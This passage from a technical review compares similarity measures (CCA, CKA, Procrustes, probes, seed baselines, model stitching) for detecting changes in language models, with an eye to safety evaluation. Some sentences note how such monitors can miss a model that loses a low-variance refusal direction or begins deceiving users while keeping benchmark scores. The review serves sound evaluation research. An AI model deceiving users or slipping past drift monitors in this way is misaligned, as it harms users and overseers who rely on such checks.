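| Average canonical correlation over the dimensions that both layers could share, where 1 is a perfect match | 1 | 1 |
| Can a linear decoder read x₁? | Yes, from both | From B only |

CCA correctly matches A with B, since B contains everything in A, but it also gives B and C a perfect score because they share x₂. Only the decoder distinguishes the two cases, because its user specifies the task.

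Kornblith and colleagues derived a formula that explains the CKA scores. It compares every principal component of one layer with every principal component of the other, and weights each comparison by the product of the two components' variances. CCA weights all the comparisons equally. In layer B, x₂ has 100 times the variance of x₁, so agreement about x₂ can count 10,000 times as much as agreement about x₁. CKA therefore depends mainly on the high-variance directions, whether or not later layers use them.

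CKA gives the most weight to high-variance directions, which can be an advantage because training tends to reproduce them. In Kornblith and colleagues' image classifiers, the last hidden layer had 64 neurons, but networks from two seeds shared a space of only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. The other dimensions varied much more from run to run. For a safety evaluation, though, this weighting is risky. If the direction that controls whether a model refuses dangerous requests accounts for little of a layer's variance, the model could lose it with hardly any effect on CKA.

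### Whether the scores track function

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed that a measure of dissimilarity should be specific, staying low when a change doesn't affect function, and sensitive, rising when a change does. *ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark of similarity measures, credits the paper as the first to ground similarity in the performance of probes, small classifiers that read some property from a layer.

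One test of specificity compared versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed. According to PWCCA, the seventh layers of two such models were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of the same model. CKA did better, rating the two seventh layers as closer to each other than to layers 4 or 10. Procrustes rated two layers of one model as further apart than the same layer under two seeds once the two layers were four or five apart.

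One sensitivity test deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the distance from the original layer exceeded the typical distance between two seeds. This was an early use of a seed baseline. During the deletions, the test also measured how well a linear probe could still tell positive from negative sentences. The probe began at 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

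| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change stood out from seed variation | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the damage until the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Procrustes is more sensitive because it compares the spread of the activations along each direction, while CKA uses squared spreads, so the directions with the largest spread dominate. In the example above, losing x₁ likewise changes Procrustes by about 0.5% of its range, but CKA by only 0.005%.

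These tests assume that differences between seeds should be small, which is not always true. Ding and colleagues therefore also took sets of networks, measured each one's distance from the best performer in the set, and checked whether the more distant networks differed more in performance. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 if the two orderings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

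| What varied between networks | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Reading sentiment with a probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Reading sentiment with a probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs that mislead through shared words | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
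| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Seed of an image classifier | Corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.041 | Not computable |

Procrustes was at or near the best on each of the first three rows, while CKA and PWCCA each had a weakness. PWCCA did not work on the images because the layers had more neurons than there were inputs.

The row for fine-tuning seeds is the most encouraging for anyone hoping to detect problems from a model's internal representations. The models did equally well on ordinary examples, but their accuracy on the misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. The distances were computed only from activations on ordinary examples, yet they still carried some information about which models would fail on the misleading pairs. So part of what looks like noise between seeds reflects real differences in behaviour, and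 a measure that ignored every seed difference would miss them.

In the last three rows, where the networks differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning or were image classifiers trained from scratch, none of the measures did much better than chance. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied less in these sets, or that two sources of randomness are harder to account for at once. Either way, a small distance measured on familiar inputs is weak evidence that two separately trained models will behave alike on unfamiliar ones.

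### Manipulated and biased scores

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) concluded that in many cases one can easily manipulate CKA scores by changing a network's representations, without substantially changing what the network does.

The small example shows how little this can take. If layer B is (x₁, c·x₂) instead of (x₁, 10x₂), then

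CKA(A, B) = 1 / √(1 + c⁴)

The output is the same for every c, but the score is 0.71 when c is 1, 0.11 when c is 3 and 0.01 when c is 10. Because changing c can produce any score above 0 and up to 1, an evaluator cannot set a universal cut-off, such as 0.9, for "similar enough". *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) makes the related criticism that CKA's numerical values have no intuitive meaning.

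CKA also has a statistical bias that has nothing to do with manipulation. Suppose that two layers contain nothing but independent random noise, with p neurons each, all of equal variance, and that an evaluator compares them on n inputs. The score should be 0. But chance correlations make the typical entry of YᵀX about √n in size, and there are p² such entries, so the numerator is about np². The denominator is about pn(n + p). The score comes out near

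p / (n + p)

With 4,096 neurons, two unrelated layers would score about 0.80 on 1,000 inputs and about 0.04 on 100,000 inputs.

This is a practical problem for language models because their layers are wide. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that uncorrected CKA increased when random noise was added to a model's representations or when the pairing of inputs was scrambled. Its main measure is a corrected version of CKA.

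The bias arises because the usual formula includes terms that compare an input with itself. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) describes a standard correction that leaves out these terms. If the recorded neurons are only a sample of a larger population, a similar bias remains in the denominator because neurons are also compared with themselves, and the paper provides an estimator for that case. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) combines both corrections to obtain an unbiased estimate of a related distance, which makes it easier to test whether a measured difference could be due to chance. An evaluator who records every neuron in a layer mainly needs the correction for inputs.

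These corrections stop CKA from giving high similarity scores to noise. They don't change which directions it weights most heavily, so layers B and C would still look alike no matter how many inputs one used.

### A proposed alarm for drift

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes a measure for monitoring language models after training. It lists the cosine distances between the representations of every pair of inputs, once for the original model and once for the changed one, then ranks each list. The drift is 1 minus the rank correlation between the two lists, so it is zero if every pair keeps its rank.

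Raju made small low-rank changes to the weights of language models, in the form used by LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs little compute. If a model's accuracy fell by less than 1%, Raju treated it as stable and counted any alarm as false. Across 124 such observations, Procrustes gave a false alarm in 38.7% and the new measure in 6.5%. But the preprint is inconsistent, since its introduction and results section both give 44% for Procrustes, and the results section gives 7.3% for both the new measure and CKA. By the results section's figures, the new measure is no better than CKA at avoiding false alarms.

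The comparison with Procrustes also depends heavily on the alarm threshold, which the preprint does not state. The measures have different scales. For the smallest weight changes, Procrustes gave a drift of 1.50% and the new measure 0.04%, so any shared threshold would produce more alarms with Procrustes. Raju also ran a threshold-independent analysis, which gives the probability that a damaged model scores higher than a stable one. The results were nearly equal, at 0.990 for the new measure, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. With thresholds that allowed 5% false alarms, the new measure did modestly better, detecting 90.2% of the damaged models compared with 85.4% for Procrustes.

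Raju attributes the measure's ability to detect drift to its sensitivity to rotations, which don't affect CKA or Procrustes. But the drift formula uses cosine distances, which don't change when a layer is rotated. The measure also fails on the small example, where the rank correlation is 0 for A and B, which compute the same function, and 0.87 for B and C, which don't.

In another experiment, Raju compared 23 pairs of models described as base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The average drift was 25.1% by the new measure and 12.9% by CKA. One pair was actually two versions of Pythia-1B, the second trained on deduplicated data. Its drift was 10.6%, close to the 10.9% that instruction tuning caused in Qwen2-0.5B. Retraining a model on deduplicated data can therefore change its geometry about as much as instruction tuning changes another model's.

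More importantly, Raju measured accuracy rather than alignment, by testing whether a classifier could tell positive from negative sentences using the model's representations. A model could keep its score on that test and start deceiving its users, and an alarm worth heeding would then be counted as false. The false-alarm rates therefore don't measure how often an alarm would indicate misalignment.

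### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which layers of two networks correspond? | Bias-corrected CKA | Barely registers low-variance directions |
| Can a linear map turn one layer into the other? | CCA | Needs many more inputs than neurons, and gives noise as much weight as signal |
| Has the layer's geometry changed, including in its smaller directions? | Procrustes, after scaling | Also registers many harmless changes |
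| Do individual neurons or labelled features keep their roles? | A neuron-by-neuron match, with no rotation | Treats a harmless rotation as a change |
| Does the layer still carry a particular property? | A linear decoder trained on that property | Covers only the properties someone thought to test |
| Can the later layers of one network use the other's representations? | Model stitching | The trained map may do some of the work |
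| Has the model become misaligned? | None of these | Requires evidence about harmful behaviour |

The fourth question is the easiest to answer with the wrong measure. Klabunde and colleagues point out that ignoring rotations makes no sense when the axes have a meaning, for instance when one axis runs from "dark" to "bright". They describe a version of Procrustes that allows only reordering of the axes. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning usually doesn't require even reordering, since the neurons still correspond.

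It is best to choose the measures before seeing any results, because there are so many that an evaluator who wants a particular result can usually find one that gives it. Using two measures with different weaknesses is safer than relying on one, and disagreements between them can be useful. If CCA stays high while CKA falls, the two layers may hold much the same information but weight it differently. If CKA stays high but Procrustes distance rises well above its usual level between seeds, the change is probably in low-variance directions, and the evaluator should check what those directions do before calling the models similar.

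## Measuring how much identically trained networks differ

A similarity score between two networks is hard to interpret without a seed baseline, the spread of scores between networks trained the same way from different random seeds. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, trained tiny language models on an artificial language, with ten random seeds for each of several training objectives. For each model, they measured the distance between the representations of every pair of test items, then correlated these distances between models. Models trained to predict the next token had an average correlation of about 0.71 between seeds. Retraining alone can therefore produce a correlation of 0.7 between an old and a new version of such a model, which could be mistaken for serious drift. The correlation between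 a next-token predictor and a model trained to judge whether sentences were grammatical was only about 0.08. This is far below the correlation between seeds for either objective, although the two kinds of model also saw different training sentences.

Each measurement needs its own baseline. Yang and colleagues also mapped where the brains of people learning the language had a geometry like the models'. The grammar judges' internal geometry was even more reproducible than the predictors', with correlations of about 0.77, but the brain maps from different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.11 to 0.13. An evaluator who finds that the geometry is stable therefore can't assume that everything computed from it is stable too.

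The score of untrained networks is also a useful baseline. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.674 between two language models with random, untrained weights. Having the same architecture and processing the same inputs was enough to make their representations fairly similar. A CKA of 0.67 between two trained models of that kind would therefore not be evidence that they had learned anything in common.

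### Early comparisons of image classifiers

Li and colleagues compared their four image classifiers using three methods, each allowing a looser match than the last. The first method paired individual neurons. In the first of the five convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, 17% of one network's neurons had no counterpart in the other with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

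One-to-one pairing can fail even if both networks encode the same thing. Li and colleagues give the hypothetical example of one network representing faces with six neurons and another with five, leaving the sixth without a partner. In their second method, they therefore predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. An average of 4.7 neurons gave a good prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. In the later layers, predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers could not tell whether the features were unique to each network or the fitting had gone wrong.

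The third method, spectral clustering, grouped both networks' neurons by their correlations, so that several neurons in one network could match several in the other. Li and colleagues concluded that networks share many small subspaces but divide them among individual neurons differently. Some features recurred reliably, while rarer ones appeared in only some networks.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, found less overlap than they had expected. They counted two groups of neurons, one from each network, as a match if weighted sums of either group's activations could reproduce every neuron in the other to within a fraction ε of that neuron's activity. Their algorithm starts with all the neurons in a layer and repeatedly removes those that the other network's remaining neurons cannot reproduce. The score is the share of neurons left. They trained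 five networks for each experiment and averaged the scores over the pairs. Most convolutional layers scored very low, and in deep networks the score was almost zero. Layers near the input and output sometimes scored higher, which the researchers attributed to the networks sharing the same images and correct answers.

Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks had learned different things or the measure was a bad one. The measure is strict. If the activations are centred and the best reconstruction of a neuron has a correlation of r with it, the error as a fraction of the neuron's activity is √(1 − r²). An r of 0.8 gives an error of 0.6, so with ε set at 0.5, a layer in which the best reconstruction of every neuron had a correlation of 0.8 would score zero. Their result is therefore compatible with a good deal of shared structure.

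### Layers, training stages and unfamiliar images

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, used a graded score instead of a threshold. They fitted a layer to the same layer in a network trained from another seed in three ways: with an unrestricted linear map, with a rotation or reflection (Procrustes), and with a reordering of the neurons. The score was the correlation between the two layers after fitting.

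In four convolutional image classifier designs, the scores declined with depth. Rotations did almost as well as unrestricted linear maps, so most of the difference between seeds that a linear map can remove is difference that CKA and Procrustes already don't count. Reordering did worse, scoring between 0.20 and 0.72 across the layers of ResNet-18. The range dropped to between 0.15 and 0.58 when the researchers first rotated one network's activations at random, which shows that reordering had still captured some real similarity.

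In vision transformers, the random rotation made no difference, so individual neurons did not correspond across seeds. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that ReLU may explain the contrast. A ReLU layer's outputs are never negative, and the only rotations or reflections that keep all non-negative vectors non-negative are those that reorder the neurons. The transformers use a different activation function, which leaves them freer to rotate. An evaluator who compares separately trained transformers neuron by neuron may therefore find hardly any matches, which would be normal.

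Most of the similarity appeared within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), long before accuracy peaked. In Pythia-160m, a language model with 160 million parameters, similarity between runs with different seeds peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly, while the models kept improving at predicting text up to 300 billion tokens. Kapoor and colleagues infer that the architecture and the statistics of the inputs cause most of the convergence, though they allow that their measures may miss subtle changes late in training. Either way, a high similarity score doesn't establish that two networks learned the same things then.

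They also tested the classifiers on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. Across seeds, early layers were about as similar on these images as on ordinary photographs, but later layers diverged, and they diverged more on the image sets where accuracy fell further. A baseline from ordinary photographs would therefore understate how much late layers normally differ between seeds on sketches.

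The main gap in this evidence is the small number of runs. Each convolutional design was trained with only two seeds, and the error bars come from splitting the data five ways, not from repeated training. The results give a typical level of similarity between seeds but not how much it varies between pairs, and an evaluator needs both.

### Fifty runs of a language model

PolyPythias, the set of training runs that van der Wal and colleagues released, is better suited to measuring how much runs differ. It includes runs from ten seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with 154 saved checkpoints per run.

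Agreement between seeds on individual answers was higher early in training than at the end, when it was only moderate although average accuracy was steady. It peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models had barely begun to give sensible answers, and fell to 0.5 by about step 10,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models agreed early on because they all made the same wrong default choice. Agreement between runs can therefore fall while the models improve.

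To study the internal representations, they trained probes on seven language tasks, including parts of speech, named entities and sentiment. They measured how accurately each probe classified words, how efficiently the representations encoded the labels, and how far the probe's subspace rotated between one checkpoint and the next. All three measures followed much the same course in every seed and a similar course at every model size, where the correlations between sizes averaged 0.99, 0.98 and 0.94.

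Probing by Van der Wal and colleagues shows that representations contain similar amounts of linguistic information across seeds, and that this information appears at similar points in training. This is narrower than their conclusion that the representations themselves remain similar. They fitted each probe to a single model, so two models could encode parts of speech along quite different directions and still get identical results. The angles also compare each run only with its own earlier checkpoints.

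Two of the fifty runs, both with 410 million parameters (seeds 3 and 4), were outliers. Their final accuracy on at least one task was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. Both had loss spikes (sudden jumps in training error). The researchers also used a statistical model to sort checkpoints into five states based on statistics of their weights. The two runs left the usual sequence of states long before their accuracy dropped, but predicting final performance this way still took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

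Two of the ten largest models were outliers, with visibly abnormal weights and worse scores, although the training recipe was unchanged. Unstable training is the obvious explanation, and nothing in the results suggests unintended goals. An evaluator looking for misalignment should therefore check an unusual model's training log before speculating about its aims.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used KL divergence to measure how much the predictions of five PolyPythias seeds differed. After a short initial phase, the models quickly became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged as they began to use context, and from about step 2,000 they slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase, while the smallest models ended training about as far apart as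 they had started. The results at 410 million parameters include an outlier, seed 3.

Networks trained from different seeds agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as determiners and pronouns. They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they differed more at the end of training than at the beginning. A baseline measured on everyday prose may therefore understate the normal variation on technical prompts, which contain many rare words.

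### Larger models

Repeated training runs are less common for larger models. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for almost every setting at 360 million, 1.3 billion and 3.1 billion parameters, and describes independent replication as uncommon at that scale. One of its 1.3-billion-parameter runs failed to converge, although the other two seeds of the same setting converged.

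*Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and found that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly across eight seeds. It still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) shows that averaging can hide such differences. Three seeds of its standard recipe averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a group of tasks, but their scores on a grammar benchmark spanned 1.6 points. The estimated effect of the paper's new training method on that benchmark was −0.3 points with one seed and +0.9 with another.

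Those results concern outputs. For internal representations, *Logic Before Language* (2026) computed the CKA between every pair of layers within a model and compared the resulting tables across three seeds. The average correlation between tables was above 0.99, so the layers within each model were related to one another in nearly the same way. This doesn't show that layer 10 of one model resembled layer 10 of another.

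Van der Wal and colleagues mention that another group trained a set of ten models with 7 billion parameters each, but the checkpoints were not public. So the published evidence on how representations vary across seeds comes mainly from models far smaller than the ones safety evaluators most want to check.

### Building a seed baseline

The reference runs should share one training recipe and vary everything the recipe leaves to chance. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested how much each source of chance contributes to variation in the final loss, using five runs per condition of a 300-million-parameter model. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. A standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain by about a third, so these figures are indistinguishable. Varying one source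 may be enough for the loss, but varying both takes no extra compute and avoids assuming that one is also enough for the representations.

Rerunning training with the same seed doesn't show how much networks differ across seeds. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) reran several language models this way because independent seeds were too expensive, and the final validation losses were within 0.0029 of the originals. The paper rightly presents this as a check on repeatability. A baseline built from such reruns could be far too narrow, so an ordinary network trained from a new seed might look anomalous.

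The evaluator should compare runs at the same training step, because similarity between seeds rises and falls during training. Each layer needs its own range, since late layers usually vary more than early ones. A single cut-off for the whole network would cause false alarms in the late layers and miss changes in the early ones. Every run should process the same inputs, including prompts relevant to the suspected problem, with a separate baseline for each kind of input.

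*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) follows much of this pattern on a small scale. It trained networks from 30 seeds, compared corresponding parts of the networks within each training condition, and repeated the comparison on different subsets of the inputs. Although 30 runs give 435 pairs, only the 30 runs are independent.

### How unusual is one suspect run?

Ten reference runs give 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. Each run belongs to nine of them, so one odd run affects a fifth of the data. To see how much this matters, suppose that the distance between runs i and j is

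dᵢⱼ = m + aᵢ + aⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where m is the overall average, aᵢ is run i's tendency to be far from the others, and eᵢⱼ is peculiar to the pair. Let a and e be independent, each with a variance of 1. The average distance over all pairs of n runs then has a variance of

4/n + 2/(n(n − 1))

For ten runs this variance is 0.42, which gives a standard error of 0.65. Someone who treated the 45 pairs as independent would divide the variance of a single distance, 3, by 45 and get a standard error of 0.26, which is too small by a factor of two and a half.

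The unit of analysis therefore has to be the run. A simple test takes the suspect and the ten reference runs together and computes each one's average distance from the other ten. If the suspect is an ordinary product of the recipe, all eleven runs are equally likely to have the largest average. The chance that the suspect comes first is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the p-value cannot be lower than that however extreme the suspect is. In general

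p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of reference runs and k is how many of them are at least as unusual as the suspect.

| Reference runs | Pairs among them | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.09 |
| 19 | 171 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 4,851 | 0.01 |

Reaching the conventional significance threshold of 0.05 requires nineteen reference runs. Ranking the suspect against the 45 pairs instead gives a spurious figure of 1/46, or about 0.02.

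An evaluator can get smaller p-values from ten runs by assuming that the distances follow a normal distribution. This is risky because ten runs give almost no information about how often extreme values occur, and PolyPythias had two outliers among ten models of one size. Measuring in standard deviations causes another problem if the mean and standard deviation come from ten runs that include the suspect run. That run can then never be more than 9/√10, or about 2.85, standard deviations from the mean, so a threshold of three would never flag it. The evaluator should leave the suspect run out when calculating the mean and standard deviation.

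Testing many layers creates false alarms too. At a threshold of 0.05, an ordinary model with 24 layers would set off 1.2 alarms on average. One remedy is to put the layers' scores on a common scale, take each run's most unusual score, and rank the runs by it. The smallest possible p-value is still 1/(n + 1).

If the suspect run comes from a changed recipe, repeating the new recipe as well may reduce the number of runs needed. With four runs of each recipe, there are 70 ways to label four runs as old and four as new. The evaluator checks whether the real labels separate the runs better than the other labelings do. Swapping the two labels gives the same separation, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. Eight runs can therefore meet a 0.05 threshold, which would take twenty runs with a single suspect. However, this design tests whether the new recipe changes representations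 in general, so it could miss one bad run.

A low p-value means that the old recipe would rarely produce a model this unusual. It does not identify the cause, since a run with loss spikes could produce a low p-value as easily as a run with unintended goals. A high p-value from a handful of runs doesn't rule out a problem either, because the test may have been unable to reach the threshold with so few runs.

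### When a model is trained only once

Developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable at any time, can rarely afford to repeat a full training run. They can instead train many small models by the same recipe. Van der Wal and colleagues argue that the stability of small models' representations strongly indicates how stable larger models' representations are. But the high correlations they report describe how probing results change over training, not how much they vary between seeds. Only their largest size produced outliers, and Fehlauer and colleagues found that large and small models converge differently. It would be safer to train several sizes, see whether the variation between seeds grows or shrinks with size, and allow a wide margin of error when extrapolating.

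A developer could also finish training the large model several times from an intermediate checkpoint, using a different data order each time. These copies would probably differ less than independent runs, because they share the early training in which much of the similarity forms. A difference no larger than those among the copies is therefore probably ordinary, but a larger one remains unexplained.

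The problem is much easier if the worry is about fine-tuning, because the developer can fine-tune the same pretrained model repeatedly with different seeds, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. Nineteen repeats may well be affordable, and they provide a proper baseline for judging whether one fine-tuned version is unusual. However, they don't show how a different pretraining run would have turned out.

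When none of this is possible, the evaluator can report the raw difference but has no grounds for calling it abnormal. The evaluator then has to judge the model by what its representations do and how it behaves, and can test both without a set of identically trained models.

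## Testing whether one network can use another's representations

Model stitching tests what a layer's representations can do by feeding them to a different network. An evaluator with two trained networks, A and B, proceeds as follows:

1. Take A's early layers, up to some chosen point, and freeze their weights so that training cannot change them. These layers are the sender.
2. Take B's layers after the corresponding point and freeze them too. These are the receiver.
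3. Put a small map between the two halves. It multiplies the sender's activations a by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b, so the receiver gets Wa + b.
4. Train only W and b, usually on the task that both networks already perform.
5. Compare the joined network with B on test data.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, call the difference the stitching penalty:

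stitching penalty = error of the joined network − error of B

If the penalty is close to zero, the receiver can do its job with A's representations.

The halves need some map between them. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2015). When they joined image classifiers without a map, the error exceeded 99%. Even two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons would fail this way. But the map must be weak, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself from almost any sender. Bansal and colleagues found that retraining the whole receiver can let an untrained sender do as well as a trained one. They therefore allowed only a linear map, which applies the same matrix at every position of an image or to every token of a text. As a check, they stitched an untrained network into a trained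 one, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers.

### Early results

Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet, an image classifier with a top-choice error of 43%, as the receiver. When the sender was a similar network trained on the same photographs, the combined network had an error of 43% if joined at the first convolutional layer and 50% if joined at the fifth. With a sender trained to recognise places instead of objects, the error rose from 43% at the first layer to 65% at the fifth. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers are generic and later ones more specific to a task. The networks differed in structure and sometimes in training data, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the random seed.

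In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) stitched together convolutional networks with the same design but different initial weights. With ResNet-20, the stitched networks were almost as accurate as the receiving network. The worst stitch they found kept 80% of the receiving network's accuracy, and wider networks did better. Bansal and colleagues (2021) reported that networks trained from different seeds could be stitched at every layer with at most about 3% extra error, although the same comparisons sometimes gave very low CKA scores.

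Bansal and colleagues took their results as evidence that all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. They named this view after the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, about happy families being alike, and contrasted it with the view that every network is a snowflake with its own incompatible internals.

Stitching has an advantage over geometric measures because it ignores activity that the receiver doesn't use. It gives the right answers in the earlier example of outputting x₁, where CKA was misleading. The hidden layers (x₁, 0) and (x₁, 10x₂) can replace each other without loss, but (0, 10x₂) cannot replace either.

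### Colour networks stitched into digit networks

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, asked whether stitching could distinguish networks that give the same answers for different reasons. They started with images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit always had its own background colour, so a network could classify the images by either shape or colour. They then trained networks on altered versions of the data in which only one of these cues worked. One network was trained to identify digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, and another to identify the background colour behind random digits.

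They used the shape network as the receiver and trained the map on the original images, where shape and colour agree. This is the usual stitching procedure, in which both networks can do the task. The shape network classified 97.8% of the images correctly on its own and 99.9% with the colour network's early layers in front of it. Every sender they tried passed at every layer.

To address the possibility that the colour network might still have let information about shape through, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a receiver trained on greyscale digits. They trained and tested the map using only colour patches. The joined network was 100% accurate at every layer. The receiver's own baseline was 99.0%, but this was measured on digits, so the difference doesn't show that the colour sender improved the receiver. An untrained sender also reached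 100% on the colour patches, which suggests that the task was easy enough to need no learned features.

Next they removed the sender. They drew ten random vectors, one per class, made thousands of noisy copies of each, and fed these to the receiver through a trained map. The noisy copies also passed the test. They then tried harder tasks with larger networks.

| Sender | Receiver | Joined network's accuracy | Receiver's accuracy on its own task |
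|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in 1,000 clusters | Photograph classifier | 100% | 76.1% |
| Photograph classifier, using ten classes | Birdsong classifier | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Classifier trained on photographs with misleading textures | Ordinary photograph classifier | 49.2% | 76.1% |

The table gives the score for the best layer in each case, and scores varied a good deal between layers. The noise scored below 5% at the two earliest points, and the photograph classifier scored only 15.4% at the earliest point of the birdsong network. So not every pair of representations can be stitched together. Smith and colleagues suggest that the sender in the last row failed because it separated its own classes poorly.

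They also found that stitching gives contradictory results about which representation is better. Bansal and colleagues had argued that if a sender improves the receiver, the sender's representation is the better one. By that argument, the colour-patch and shape networks each had the better representation, because the colour-patch network raised the shape network's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, and the shape network raised the colour-patch network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%.

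Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments with noise and colour patches depart from the original method, because the map is trained on a task that the receiver never learned. A defender of stitching could set them aside for that reason. The first experiment is harder to dismiss, and it is closest to the evaluator's problem of finding out whether two models that do the same job do it for the same reasons.

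### How a linear map can relabel clusters

A small example shows how a map this weak can make colours work in a digit network. Suppose the sender puts red patches near (4, 0) and green patches near (0, 4), while the receiver puts handwritten zeros near (1, 1) and ones near (1, −1). Let the map be

W = [[1/4, 1/4], [1/4, −1/4]]

The map W sends (4, 0) to (1, 1) and (0, 4) to (1, −1), so the joined network labels every red patch "0" and every green patch "1". It scores 100% if the test uses those labels. Swapping the two columns of W reverses the network's labels, and it can then score 100% on a test with the opposite assignment. The connection between red and "0" comes from the labels the evaluator used to train the map, not from either network.

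If the centres of the sender's clusters are linearly independent, a matrix can map them to any chosen destinations. Ten centres in a layer with hundreds of neurons will usually meet this condition. If the clusters are tight, the matrix will also map their members close to those destinations.

Smith and colleagues tested this explanation by widening the noise clusters. As the radius grew from 0.5 to 1.0, accuracy in a digit network fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. They also cut a digit classifier in two and used the map to rejoin the halves with every label shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This also worked, especially at later layers, where classes form clearer clusters.

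Weakening the map further doesn't solve the problem. When Smith and colleagues added a light penalty on the size of the map's weights, the colour network still passed at every layer. Heavier penalties made some of these stitches fail, but they also made the colour network incompatible with itself.

### Matching activations instead of answers

The usual method, task loss matching, trains the map only to make the final answers correct. Balogh and Jelasity compared it with direct matching, which chooses W and b to make the map's output as close as possible to the activations B produces for the same input. Direct matching uses no labels, and ordinary least squares gives the solution.

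They began with a test that any notion of similarity ought to pass. They stitched each layer of a network to every layer of the same network and checked which one gave the highest accuracy, which should be the layer itself. They also repeated Kornblith and colleagues' test of finding the corresponding layer in a network trained from another seed.

| Correct layer identified | Task loss matching | Direct matching |
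|---|---|---|
| Same network, ResNet-18 | 64% | 100% |
| Same network, small vision transformer | 24% | 100% |
| Different seeds, ResNet-18 | 35% | 66% |
| Different seeds, small vision transformer | 10% | 12% |

*Model Stitching*, a 2022 workshop paper, had already reported unexpectedly high accuracy from stitches of this sort, even when they joined a late layer to a much earlier one. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise activations unlike those the receiving network normally gets. The detectors could usually separate the output of task-loss maps from normal activations completely, though the joined networks were accurate. This sometimes happened even when the map joined a layer to itself and started as the identity, which was already a perfect solution. In these cases, training had moved the map's output away from normal activations towards unusual ones that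 also produced the right answers.

Direct matching prevents much of this. It should also rule out the stitch from colour patches to digits, because it fits the map to the digit network's own activations for those patches, which would not train it to turn red into "0". But Csiszárik and colleagues found that direct matching ruined accuracy at several layers where task loss matching worked well, even though the networks differed only in seed, so an evaluator who relied on it could mistake ordinary variation for a serious difference.

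Direct matching can still be misled. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* trained a sender on images in which the colour of an added pixel gave away the class. This network did hardly better than chance on ordinary images. When the experimenters stitched it into an ordinary classifier using images with the added pixel, every training method, including direct matching, reported high similarity at late layers. Both networks sort those images into the same classes, so aligning their activations also aligns their clusters.

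### Images that the sender cannot tell apart

The same paper proposes a fix based on the information the sender doesn't use. For each training image, the experimenters start with random pixels and adjust them until the sender's representation at the stitching layer nearly matches its representation of the real image. If the sender relies on colour, the synthetic image for a 7 on a red background might be a jumble of red pixels with no 7 in it.

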